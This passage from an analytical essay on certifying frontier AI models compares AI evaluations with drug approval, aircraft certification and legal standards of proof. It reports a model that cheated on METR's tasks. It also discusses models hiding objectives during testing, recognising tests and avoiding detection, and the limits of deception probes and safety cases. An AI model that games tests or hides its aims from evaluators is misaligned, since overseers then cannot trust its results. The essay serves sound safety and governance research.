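Suppose a certifier considered models with a time horizon above 24 hours too capable to release without extra safeguards. Sol would pass under METR's standard rule and fail under the other two. Even under the standard rule, it would pass only if the certifier used the central estimate, because the interval extends to 40 hours.

The right rule depends on what the certifier wants to know. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring honest software work. But a model that breaks the rules of a test has shown some skill at finding and exploiting flaws, and a certifier worried about cyberattacks shouldn't score that as inability. Leaving out the cheating runs is not neutral, because it left METR with no data on several of the longest and most informative tasks. Such long tasks were already scarce: according to The Decoder, only five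 of the 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more. The certifier should choose the rule before seeing the results, and publish it. Otherwise a developer can argue for whichever rule helps its model, and a sympathetic official can agree.

METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, because other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend suggested that Sol was not far beyond existing models. That judgment seems reasonable, but it relies partly on OpenAI's own evidence. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, although METR reports that OpenAI's review did not change METR's conclusions. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

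### What behavioural tests can't establish

Seth and Sankarapu argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) that better tests of the same kind can't fix some of these problems. They use "behavioural assurance" to mean evidence from a model's outputs, including its outputs when experts try to make it misbehave. They accept this evidence for showing that a model stays within limits on bias, is robust to specified conditions, or has a capability. They reject it for showing that a model has no hidden objective, won't deceive, shows no early signs of escaping human control, or lacks catastrophic capabilities.

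The central argument is that a model that hides an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one, so a certifier can't tell from the record which of the two was tested. This is correct if the model hides its objective perfectly. The argument is less damaging if most models with bad objectives hide them imperfectly, because tests would then catch some of them and a clean result would still be evidence, though not proof. METR took some reassurance from how openly Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. But METR added that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to avoid detection. The argument is therefore likely to get stronger as models improve.

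Seth and Sankarapu's argument is less convincing about capabilities. They think behavioural tests are often adequate for bounding narrow capabilities but not catastrophic ones. Higher stakes mean a certifier needs more evidence, but they don't by themselves change what a test can detect. In both cases the certifier has to ask whether the testers brought out everything the model could do. The distinction would be stronger with evidence that models hide dangerous capabilities more than ordinary ones.

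The claim that governments now demand proof of these properties also needs more support. It rests on a survey of 21 laws and other policy instruments, and Seth and Sankarapu checked four of them against the primary text. Even if the claim is true, a certifier can avoid much of the problem by not promising that a model has no hidden objectives.

Seth and Sankarapu propose adding evidence from inside the model. One method is a linear probe, a simple statistical tool trained to detect a property from the model's internal activity, such as whether a reply is deceptive. They cite a study in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. At those rates, if only one reply in 10,000 were deceptive, about 99 of every 100 alarms would be false. Independent testers also rarely get the access they would need to use probes. Seth and Sankarapu concede that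 a probe can give repeatable results without measuring the right thing, and they recommend a voluntary trial, not a legal requirement.

### Safety cases

The main alternative to relying on one kind of test is a safety case. Lee and colleagues define this as a documented, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. The developer breaks a claim into smaller ones, attaches evidence to each, and explains why the evidence supports that claim.

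For Larch, the main claim might be that version 1.2, used through the ordinary interface, does not materially help anyone make a pathogen. The developer could support it by arguing that the model's knowledge has important gaps, that the filters block most requests for what it does know, and that staff would notice and stop a persistent attacker. Experts could test the unfiltered model for gaps, testers could try to get past the filters, and monitoring records could help show whether staff catch persistent attackers. Reviewers could then see which parts of the argument are weak, which a single score wouldn't show.

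РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* reports that OpenAI made a similar case for combining methods in December 2026. Fixed tests allow comparisons between models but cover only known problems. Automated auditors that search for misbehaviour can find new problems but don't show how common they are in real use. Monitoring captures real behaviour, but only once the model is in use.

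A developer can also make a safety case without ruling out hidden objectives, by arguing that outside controls would keep any resulting harm within limits. Seth and Sankarapu accept that this argument is legitimate but point out that it depends on the controls working. The certificate would therefore apply only while those controls stayed in place.

The pieces of evidence in a safety case may all fail for the same reason. Suppose three methods each have a 10% chance of missing an unsafe model. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1%. But if there is also a 5% chance that the model recognises all three as tests and behaves well, the chance that all three miss it rises to about 5%. Adding two more methods with the same flaw would hardly reduce that chance.

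The developer also chooses the argument and may leave out evidence that doesn't support it. Lee and colleagues propose that a government body or accredited third party check each safety case, but the reviewer needs enough expertise to notice what is missing. Developers often argue that a new system is no worse than an existing one. Lee and colleagues note that the existing system may never have been certified, so the comparison may not show that either is safe. Safety cases worked well for aircraft and nuclear plants partly because engineers understood how those systems could fail, and they do not yet have that understanding of frontier AI.

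These are good reasons for caution, but a certifier who relied on one test score would face most of the same problems and would have no argument to examine. A safety case seems the better basis for certifying high-stakes claims, provided that the reviewer can demand more tests.

### Held-out items and expiry dates

Held-out test items are questions that the evaluator withholds from the developer to keep them out of training data. Scale AI does this with DualChem, and Gray Swan does it with its own benchmarks. Withholding questions does not prevent evaluation awareness, because a model may recognise a question as a test without having seen it before.

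Keeping test items private also makes it harder for outsiders to check the work. An evaluator could let a second evaluator rerun the test under confidentiality, and publish old items when it retires them. It will have to retire them eventually because each use risks a leak. According to Infobae, OpenAI also warns that a newer model may recognize a test environment that an older one treated as real. A certificate should therefore name the test version as well as the model version.

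An expiry date limits the claim further. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, argue that evidence about an AI system loses value as users adapt, developers retrain models and conditions change. They would set the interval between certifications by how fast this happens, which could mean years for a stable classifier but weeks for some AI agents. As an illustration, they write confidence at time t as:

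Conf(t) ≈ Conf₀ × e^(−λ(t − t₀))

Here Conf₀ is the confidence at the time of the test, t₀, and λ (lambda) is the rate of decay. If a certifier started at 99% confidence, needed at least 95%, and lost about 1% a month, the certificate would last roughly four months. Srivastava and Sah don't derive the curve from data, and they note that real decay often comes in jumps. For example, one published trick for getting past Larch's filters could undermine its certificate in a day.

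A certificate should therefore expire on a fixed date or when a listed event occurs, whichever comes first. These events would include the changes in the table above, a serious incident, and the discovery of a method that reliably defeats a tested safeguard. Where the developer carries the burden of proof, it would have to supply new evidence to renew the certificate. An expired or missing certificate would not be evidence of danger.

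Short expiry periods cost money, and many certificates would lapse early anyway because developers replace their models quickly. Gray Swan lists five models from Google and OpenAI under dates between 10 and 18 November 2026. Expiry dates matter more for older models that businesses keep using. They have the least practical effect on open-weight models, because copies remain in circulation after the certificate ends and anyone can alter them. A certificate for an open-weight model can cover only the original file, and it shouldn't rely on safeguards that users could remove.

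## The evidence that drug and aircraft regulators require

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) proposes three existing regulators as models for AI: the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for controlling each stage of development, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for certifying designs, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for preventing accidents. Under the FDA's and FAA's licensing schemes, a company needs permission before it can sell a new drug or deliver a new type of airliner. The FDA bases its decisions mainly on experiments with the finished product, while the FAA relies much more on analysis of the design, because no feasible test could show that an airliner is as reliable as the agency's rules require.

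### What a drug company has to show

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, a company can't market a new drug until the FDA approves its application, which must include full reports of studies of the drug's safety and effectiveness. The grounds for refusal in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) include "insufficient information" to determine safety and a lack of "substantial evidence" of effectiveness. The company therefore carries the burden of proof on both, and the FDA can refuse a drug without showing that it is dangerous or ineffective.

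According to Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised "substantial Evidence" Draft Guidance*, the law defines substantial evidence as adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug will have the effect its label claims when used as directed. The company therefore has to prove a limited claim, which it helps to write. The definition contains no probability, but the FDA supplies numerical thresholds through its statistical practice.

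The Code of Federal Regulations' *Adequate and well-controlled studies* (2010) sets out what makes a drug study "adequate and well-controlled". Researchers must compare the drug with a control, such as a placebo, another dose or an established treatment. They normally assign patients at random and take steps against bias, such as hiding who received which treatment. The drug must be standardised in identity, strength, quality and purity, since otherwise the result would not apply to what patients later buy.

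If a trial finds no difference between a new drug and an established one, both may have worked or neither may have. The regulation therefore also requires the company to explain why the trial could have detected a difference. The same ambiguity arises when an AI test finds nothing wrong, and positive controls address it by showing that the test could have detected a problem.

The study plan should describe the analysis before the results are known. Suppose a company measured 20 unrelated outcomes for a drug that does nothing, and each had a 2.5% chance of showing a benefit by luck. The company would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one apparent success to report. AI evaluators have the same freedom to choose what to report if they pick the scoring rule after seeing the results. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the choice of rule changed the result from 11 hours to over 270.

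A company can also ask the FDA to agree in writing on the design and size of its main trials. Once testing begins, the FDA can change the agreement only if the company consents or a senior reviewer identifies a substantial scientific issue. This protects companies from the FDA raising its requirements midway, and AI developers would presumably want similar protection.

### One trial or two

The FDA long read the law as generally requiring two successful trials. In 1997 Congress confirmed that one could be enough if the company also had confirmatory evidence, such as data on how the drug works or on related drugs. In February 2026 Makary, the FDA's commissioner, and Prasad, who ran its centre for vaccines and other biological products, announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would be the new default.

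It is doubtful whether that single-trial default is in force. Both men had left by the end of May. The FDA's revised draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), came out in June and explains how companies can rely on one trial, but Mondaq points out that it doesn't make one trial the default. In August, the FDA still marked the draft "not for implementation".

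In July the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, disowned two other journal articles by the same pair, according to BioSpace's *FDA disavows Makary, Prasad’s papers as lawmaker blasts ‘shoot-from-the-hip’ policymaking*. He has since also resigned, and Bascom and Cooper (2026) reported on 1 December, in *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*, that Sara Brenner had been named to replace him. The 1997 law is still the most secure authority on what the FDA requires. Under that law, one trial with confirmatory evidence may suffice, but the FDA may ask for more.

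In practice the change began much earlier. Kaplan (2026) found in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* that from 2017 the most common number of studies supporting a new drug's approval was one. The default still matters because it affects who has to justify departing from it. The law firm Arnold & Porter suggests in *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance On Demonstrating Substantial Evidence Of Effectiveness*, published on Mondaq, that under the draft the FDA may have to justify requiring a second trial.

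Prasad and Makary give the statistical case for requiring two trials before rejecting it. A drug that does nothing has a 250 in 10,000 chance of succeeding in one trial by luck, but only about a 6 in 10,000 chance of succeeding in two. If a working drug succeeds in 90% of trials, one success has a likelihood ratio of about 0.028 (0.025 divided by 0.9), and two successes have a ratio of about 0.0008. Even one successful trial, the FDA's weaker option, is far stronger evidence than Larch's 500 harmless replies, which had a ratio of 0.78.

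Whether one trial is enough depends on the prior odds that the drug works. If half of the drugs in final trials work, a success leaves a 2.7% chance that the drug does not work. If only one in ten works, that chance is 20%, and a second success would lower it to 0.7%. Prasad and Makary argue, in effect, that biology has improved the prior odds because companies now know much more about how a drug acts before they test it. That seems true of some drugs but not others, and they accept that a drug with a vague mechanism may need a second trial. They are also right that two trials with the same bad design can both mislead.

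The FDA openly varies its standard with the harm an error would do. In its June notice, it accepts "somewhat greater uncertainty about effectiveness" in critical settings, where rejecting or delaying a drug that works would do great harm. An AI certifier who sets a ratio between the harms of wrongly certifying and wrongly refusing makes the same kind of choice, though the FDA doesn't reduce it to one number.

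### Benefit, risk and what appears after approval

The "substantial evidence" standard applies to effectiveness. For safety, the FDA judges whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks for the labelled use, and it sets no universal limit on side effects. A drug that damages the heart might therefore be acceptable for treating a fatal cancer but not for treating headaches.

Drug trials are also too small to find rare side effects. ICH E1, an international guideline that the FDA adopted in the 1990s, expects about 1,500 people to have taken a drug meant for long-term treatment of a condition that isn't life-threatening. By the rule of three, a side effect that none of them suffered could still affect one patient in 500. Standard S for Larch is twice as strict.

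Because some uncertainty remains at approval, the FDA keeps monitoring the drug afterward. Companies must report serious, unexpected side effects within 15 days, and the agency can require further studies. It can also withdraw approval if new information shows that substantial evidence is lacking, under the provision quoted in *Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Ass'n v. Richardson* (1970, Justia). Merck's painkiller Vioxx shows the limits of this system. The FDA approved it in 1999, and millions of people had used it by the time Merck withdrew it in 2004. Merck did so after a later trial found roughly twice as many heart attacks and strokes among patients who took the drug as among those on placebo.

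### One catastrophic failure in a billion hours

The FAA approves the design of an aircraft and all its parts through a type certificate, and separately approves the factory that builds it. FAA rules for airliners grade each possible system failure by its consequences. A catastrophic failure, one that would probably destroy the aircraft and kill many people, must be "extremely improbable". Under FAA guidance, this means a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. No single fault may cause such a failure, however unlikely the fault. The limit for "hazardous" failures, the next grade down, is one in ten million per flight hour.

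Regulators derived the figure of one in a billion from a measured accident rate. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faulty systems caused about a tenth of these accidents. Regulators wanted new designs to have no more than one system-caused accident per ten million hours. They assumed, somewhat arbitrarily, that an airliner has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them, which gives each a limit of one in a billion flight hours.

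To show by testing, with 95% confidence, that a system fails no more than once in a billion flight hours, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure. That would take one aircraft flying day and night about 340,000 years, or a thousand aircraft about 340 years. A change to the design could mean starting the test again.

Engineers avoid this for hardware by testing parts separately. If two independent pumps each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. This method is harder to apply to software, because software failures come from design mistakes, which identical copies share.

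Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined possible ways around this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Developers can fix errors as they find them and extrapolate the falling failure rate, but reaching one in a billion this way takes far too much testing. They can also have separate teams write several versions and take the majority output. If the versions failed independently, the calculation for the pumps would apply. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of one program on a million inputs in 1986, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli mainly object that nobody can confirm independence at the required level without doing the infeasible amount of testing.

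Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion from probability theory in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose a tester starts with no view about the failure rate, treats all rates as equally plausible, and sees a program run for t hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another s hours without failing is then:

t / (t + s)

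A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing. A fleet of 1,000 airliners might fly 90 million hours over its life, so a tester would need about nine billion failure-free hours to be 99% sure that the program would never fail in service. A tester who starts out confident in the program needs fewer hours, but most of the final confidence then comes from the starting assumption rather than the test.

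Neither result implies that the software is unreliable. A program may well meet the target without anyone being able to show it by testing.

### What regulators do instead

Engineers analyse the design by starting from a catastrophe, such as the loss of control, and working backwards through every combination of faults that could cause it. They use measured failure rates for the hardware, but normally assign no probability of failure to the software. The worse the consequences of a software error, the more strictly the developer has to control how it writes and checks the code.

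DO-178C, the industry standard that the FAA accepts, sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic and 26 for software whose failure would have only minor effects. Developers must trace each requirement to the code and to a test, and people who didn't write the code must check much of the work. For software whose failure could be catastrophic, tests must also show that every condition in every decision can change that decision's outcome.

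Nobody has shown that meeting 71 objectives produces a failure rate of one in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini were sceptical of such claims because evidence about a process is a weak guide to how often the product will fail. Aviation's good safety record is some evidence that the method works, but that record took decades to build, on designs that changed slowly. The first certifiers of frontier AI would face the same scepticism with no comparable record to answer it.

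### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. A software function called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down, and the pilots couldn't recover.

MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. The FAA's rule against single faults did not prevent this because it applies only to failures graded as catastrophic. Boeing had graded an MCAS malfunction lower because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct it. This wrong assumption therefore reduced the amount of evidence that Boeing needed. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in September 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the several alarms that a failed sensor would set off.

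During development, Boeing expanded MCAS to work at lower speeds and raised the limit on how far it could move the tail surface at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, concluded in October 2019 that the certification documents contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete function. It also found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

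The FAA had delegated much of the certification to Boeing's own employees. In its final report of September 2020, the Democratic staff of the House transportation committee blamed faulty assumptions, concealment by Boeing and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. According to the report, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of respondents with delegated authority reported undue pressure.

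Some inquiries condemned delegation, but a committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary called the system effective in January 2020 and doubted that certifying the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would have made it safer. That doubt is plausible, since FAA staff working from the same incomplete documents could have made the same mistake. But it is a weak defence of delegation, because the people who knew more worked for the manufacturer and, as the House staff found, did not always pass on what they knew. Congress seems to have taken that view, since in December 2020 it required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, gave the FAA approval over individual delegates, and banned interference with their work.

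Monitoring after approval also failed. Weeks after the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS. The agency told pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, but the second crash happened before the fix was ready.

Grading hazards is probably the most important task for an AI certifier not to leave to the developer. If Larch's developer may decide that a persistent attacker would soon give up, that decision also determines how much evidence the developer must produce about persistent attackers.

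### What AI lacks

Drugs have a labelled use and airliners have operating limits. Doctors can prescribe a drug for other purposes, but they know which use the evidence covers. A general-purpose model has no single use, because people use it for homework, medical questions and running other software. A certifier can and should write a narrow label for Larch, such as "pathogen requests through the ordinary interface". But the people the certifier most worries about will ignore the label and search for the model's weakest point. Airliner certifiers have less of this problem, because they mostly worry about weather, wear and honest mistakes.

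Drug and aircraft regulators also agree on what counts as harm, such as deaths in a trial or plane crashes. Larch's graders count "usable help", which is only a stand-in for the chance of an epidemic. The FDA sometimes accepts stand-ins too. Prasad and Makary recall that it approved the leukaemia drug imatinib in 2001 on the basis of blood counts, and that national data later showed a dramatic change in deaths. But nobody knows how much a given number of helpful replies raises the chance of an attack, and finding out would require data from real attacks. Weighing benefit against risk is also harder for Larch, because a patient who accepts a drug's side effects also gets its benefit, while the victims of an epidemic may never have used Larch.

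The instability of AI models looks like a smaller obstacle, because testers can rerun an automated evaluation in days, whereas a drug trial can take years. Frequent retesting is therefore practical for common harms, but not for harms so rare that each test needs experts to check tens of thousands of replies.

The lack of a causal theory of failure is more serious. The FDA has approved many drugs without knowing how they work, because a controlled trial can measure the effect anyway. Aircraft regulators can't measure a failure rate of one in a billion, but they understand metal fatigue and electrical faults well enough to calculate it for most of the aircraft. A certifier can neither measure the rate of rare, catastrophic harm from a frontier model nor calculate it from an understanding of how the model fails.

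That certifier could still set a lower standard for the model if it required other safeguards. The designers of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor backed up its computerised protection system with a simpler one that uses no software, so the safety case did not need near-perfect software. A comparable safeguard for pathogens would be for companies that make DNA to order to screen those orders for dangerous sequences. That screening can also fail, but tricking Larch would not by itself make it fail.

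## How certification compares with fact-finding in court

The FDA can tell a drug company to run another trial, and an AI certifier could tell Larch's developer to run another test, but a court usually has to decide on the evidence the two sides bring, even if it is poor. Courts have therefore developed rules for deciding under uncertainty. The designers of a certification scheme could borrow some of these rules but not all, because a court mostly asks what happened on one past occasion, whereas a certifier asks how a product will behave.

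### Three standards of proof

In most American civil cases, such as a claim for damages, the claimant has to prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence, which means showing that it is more likely true than not. Some more serious civil decisions, such as whether to commit someone to a hospital against their will, require "clear and convincing evidence". In a criminal trial, the prosecution has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The same allegation can be proved under one standard and not another. A criminal jury acquitted O.J. Simpson of murder in 1995, but a civil jury later held him liable for the same deaths.

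The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* describes a school of thought that translates legal standards of proof into probabilities: above 50% for preponderance, about 75% to 80% for clear and convincing evidence, and perhaps 95% for proof beyond reasonable doubt. Only the first figure is close to what courts say. Judges rarely put a number on reasonable doubt, and one federal appeals court thought that attempts to define it at all only "muddy the water".

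The legal scholar Laurence Tribe objected in 1971 that formulas would lead jurors to see their task as mechanical and forget its human side. That objection seems much weaker for officials who certify software, because they are not judging a defendant and a stated number lets the public see how much risk they have accepted.

### A threshold from the costs of error

Legal theorists derive the right threshold from the costs of the two possible errors. Let p be the probability, given the evidence, that a claim is true. Let C_FP be the cost of accepting the claim if it is false (a false positive), and C_FN the cost of rejecting it if it is true (a false negative). Accepting then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and rejecting has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Accepting is the cheaper choice when:

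p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

In an ordinary civil case, wrongly awarding damages hurts the defendant about as much as wrongly refusing them hurts the claimant, so the threshold is 0.5, which is the preponderance standard. For criminal cases, the English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91.

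The ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions depends on the strength of the evidence in the cases that reach court as well as on the standard of proof, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. So courts won't necessarily wrongly acquit ten people for each one they wrongly convict. The encyclopedia adds that a threshold of 0.5 minimises the expected rate of errors overall. A stricter standard therefore produces more errors in total but fewer wrongful convictions, which are the worse kind.

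A certifier tests the claim that a model is acceptable, so a false positive means certifying an unacceptable model. If that error is 100 times as bad as refusing an acceptable model, the threshold for certification is a probability of 100/101, or about 99%, that the model is acceptable. Kaur states the same rule in terms of odds, but calls false certification a false negative because the paper's hypothesis is that the model is unsafe.

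### One test result under four standards

If an unsafe model gives harmful replies to one prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable model to one in 2,000, a clean result on 520 prompts is 0.77 times as likely from the unsafe model as from the acceptable one. Starting from even odds, this likelihood ratio gives a 43.5% probability (0.77/1.77) that the model is unsafe and a 56.5% probability that it is acceptable.

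Someone applying the preponderance standard would find the model acceptable. A certifier who considers a missed danger 100 times worse than a wrongful refusal would not, because the probability that the model is unacceptable is 43.5% and would have to be below about 1%. The table shows how many clean replies each standard requires, assuming the same harm rates and even starting odds.

| Standard | Probability that the model is acceptable | Clean replies needed |
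|---|---|---|
| Preponderance of the evidence | Above 50% | 1 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | 75% | 2,196 |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | 95% | 5,885 |
| Certifier with costs of 100 to 1 | 99% | 9,204 |

One harmless reply is enough in the first row because the decision is balanced at even odds, so any favourable evidence tips it. A legislature might well write "more likely than not" into a certification law, since lawyers know the phrase. Under that standard, however, the starting odds would decide most cases and the test would make little difference.

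The standard in the last row is stricter than a criminal court's would be at 95%. This may be reasonable because wrongly refusing a certificate usually does far less damage than wrongly convicting someone, which can ruin an innocent person's life.

Real evidence often doesn't come with such tidy ratios. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model cannot scheme, meaning pursue hidden aims against its developer's wishes. For each body of evidence, two of the reviewers considered whether it would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They reported no point estimates in the main text, because the probabilities were highly subjective and the items of evidence overlapped. They found that the exercise forced them to examine the evidence from different angles, but its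 outputs were not directly useful. The main disputes in the review were about other questions, such as whether the tests measured the right ability and whether the results would carry over to real use. A numerical threshold therefore suits a count of harmful replies better than it suits a whole safety case.

A certifier should also apply the threshold to the whole claim, which civil courts don't quite do. A claimant has to prove each element of the case by a preponderance, for example that a driver was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury. If these two elements are independent and each is 60% likely, there is only a 36% chance that both are true, yet the claimant wins. Philosophers call this the conjunction paradox. Standard S has several parts too, since it covers many languages and users who try to trick the model. A certifier who was 99% sure of each of five independent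 parts would be only 95% sure that Larch met them all.

### When neither side can prove its case

When the evidence is too weak to settle a case, a court must still decide it, and does so by applying the burden of proof, as *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) explains.

The burden of proof decides more cases when the standard of proof is stricter. Suppose again that the model has a 43.5% chance of being unsafe. Under the preponderance standard, the developer could prove that the model is acceptable and the government could not prove that it is unsafe, so the developer wins whoever carries the burden. If the standard is 75%, neither side can prove its case, so the side that carries the burden loses. A legislature that sets a strict standard should therefore take particular care in deciding who carries the burden.

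Some legal systems also separate the burden of production, a duty to present enough evidence for the issue to be considered, from the burden of persuasion, a duty to convince the decision-maker. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would put a heavy burden of production on AI developers but apparently no burden of persuasion.

A certifier can leave the question open and ask for more tests, an option that trial courts mostly lack. Some legal systems have, however, allowed findings other than guilty and not guilty. For centuries, Scottish juries could return a third verdict, "not proven", but the Scottish Parliament voted in 2025 to abolish it. In California, as Martin Smith notes in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, a defendant found not guilty can ask the judge for a ruling of "factual innocence". An ordinary acquittal means only that the prosecution failed to prove guilt, so it resembles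 the absence of a certificate.

### What an expert has to show

American judges do not let juries hear every expert. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party that calls an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets four conditions:

- The expert's specialist knowledge will help the judge or jury.
- The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
- It comes from reliable principles and methods.
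- The opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

The leading case is *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). The families of two children with serious birth defects sued the maker of Bendectin, a drug the mothers had taken for morning sickness. The company's expert had reviewed the published studies of human patients and found none that linked the drug to birth defects. The families' experts relied on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and a reanalysis of the human data. The lower courts excluded this evidence because scientists did not generally accept the methods.

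The Supreme Court held that general acceptance is only one consideration. A judge may also ask whether anyone has tested the method, whether it has been peer reviewed, what its error rate is, and whether standards govern its use. The appeals court then applied the new approach and excluded the families' evidence again.

Larch's evaluation would meet some criteria better than others. It is testable because anyone with access to the same version can repeat it. Its error rate is unknown unless the testers ran positive controls and checked how often the graders disagreed. Few settled standards exist for writing pathogen requests or grading the replies. A judge might still admit the result, especially if the expert claimed only that these testers found no usable help in these 500 replies.

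An expert who went on to say that Larch meets S would have more trouble getting that opinion admitted. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician blamed his lung cancer on industrial chemicals called PCBs. His experts relied partly on studies in which infant mice developed tumours after massive doses. The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude their testimony, because a judge may find "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the opinion. There seems to be a similar gap between results from English requests sent without any tricks and a conclusion that covers every major language and determined attackers.

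Kaur measured such a gap by comparing two public sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real chatbot queries. The test prompts had a textual similarity score of about 0.18 with each other and under 0.06 with the real queries. A clean result on one set of prompts doesn't limit how high the harm rate could be on another, unless the tester can justify an assumption that links them. But the real queries came from ordinary users, so this comparison can't show how much the test prompts differ from what an attacker would send.

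*Daubert* concerns whether a jury may hear the evidence, not whether the evidence is enough to prove the claim. Larch's result could pass Rule 702 and still be much too weak to prove that Larch meets S. A certifier needs to check both admissibility and sufficiency, and existing AI schemes are weak on the first. Levy and Perl point out that Articles 9 and 15 of the EU's AI Act call for technical documentation without specifying what form the evidence must take. Reliable application of the methods is the last of the four conditions in Rule 702, but California's SB 813 doesn't require anyone to check that a designated evaluator applied its methods reliably to a particular model.

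### Cross-examination, reasons and appeal

The Supreme Court could be fairly relaxed in *Daubert* about "shaky but admissible evidence" because the other side can challenge it. In a federal civil case, a hired expert must normally give the opponent a written report that states the expert's opinions, the data behind them, the fee, and the cases in which the expert has testified in the past four years. The opposing lawyer can then question the expert in front of the judge or jury. In Larch's case, a lawyer might ask how many earlier runs had failed, who chose the graders, and why nobody had tried French.

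In the certification schemes proposed so far, nobody has the job of arguing against the certificate, as an opposing lawyer would in court. The developer wants the certificate, and the evaluator may want to be hired again. The people with most to lose from a false certification don't know that they are at risk. A certifier could pay a separate team to argue against each certificate, with access to the whole test record. Outside reviews of safety cases already provide some of this scrutiny, but a reviewer without a lawyer's power to demand documents is in a much weaker position.

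A court can reach the wrong result even when an opposing side can challenge the evidence. In 1999, an English jury convicted Sally Clark of murdering her two infant sons. A paediatrician had testified that the chance of two unexplained cot deaths in a family like hers was one in 73 million. This figure came from squaring the chance of a single death, one in 8,543, as if the two deaths were independent. AI evaluators make the same mistake when they count 25 rewordings of a question as 25 independent trials.

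The Court of Appeal quashed Clark's convictions in 2003, after it emerged that a pathologist had not disclosed laboratory results. Norman Fenton and Martin Neil later built a probability model of the case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the evidence at trial raised the model's probability of guilt from about 8% to 70%, and evidence that one of the boys had been ill then reduced it to less than 0.5%. Of the practices a certifier could borrow from the courts, a duty to disclose every test run might be more useful than cross-examination, which is of limited use to someone who doesn't know what is missing.

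Courts are less impressive at giving reasons. A federal judge who decides a civil case without a jury must set out findings of fact and conclusions of law, but a jury usually announces only its verdict. A certifier could easily do better by publishing the evidence, the threshold and the reasoning.

On appeal, higher courts decide legal questions afresh but defer heavily to the trial court on facts. Certification has the additional problem that sometimes nobody wants to appeal. A developer whose model is refused has an obvious motive to challenge the decision, but when an agency grants a certificate, the only party in the process has got what it wanted. False certifications are therefore the errors most likely to go unchallenged.

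The table compares certification with a civil trial, because a criminal trial is further from it on almost every point.

| | Civil trial | Certification |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | What happened on a past occasion, and is the defendant liable for it? | Will this model stay within a stated limit, under stated conditions? |
| Burden of proof | Usually on the claimant | On the developer in most proposals |
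| Default if the evidence is insufficient | The claimant loses | No certificate, which blocks release only under a licensing scheme |
| Standard of proof | Usually preponderance | Often unstated |
| Adversary | An opponent who can see and attack the evidence | Usually none |
| Reasons | From judges, but not usually from juries | Only if the scheme requires them |
| Finality | Binds the parties once appeals end, and courts seldom reopen it | Should lapse when the model changes or new evidence appears |

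### The puzzle of bare statistics

Courts are reluctant to hold someone liable on statistics alone, even when the statistics seem to meet the standard of proof. The same reluctance would be a serious problem for certification, because a count of harmful replies is a statistic.

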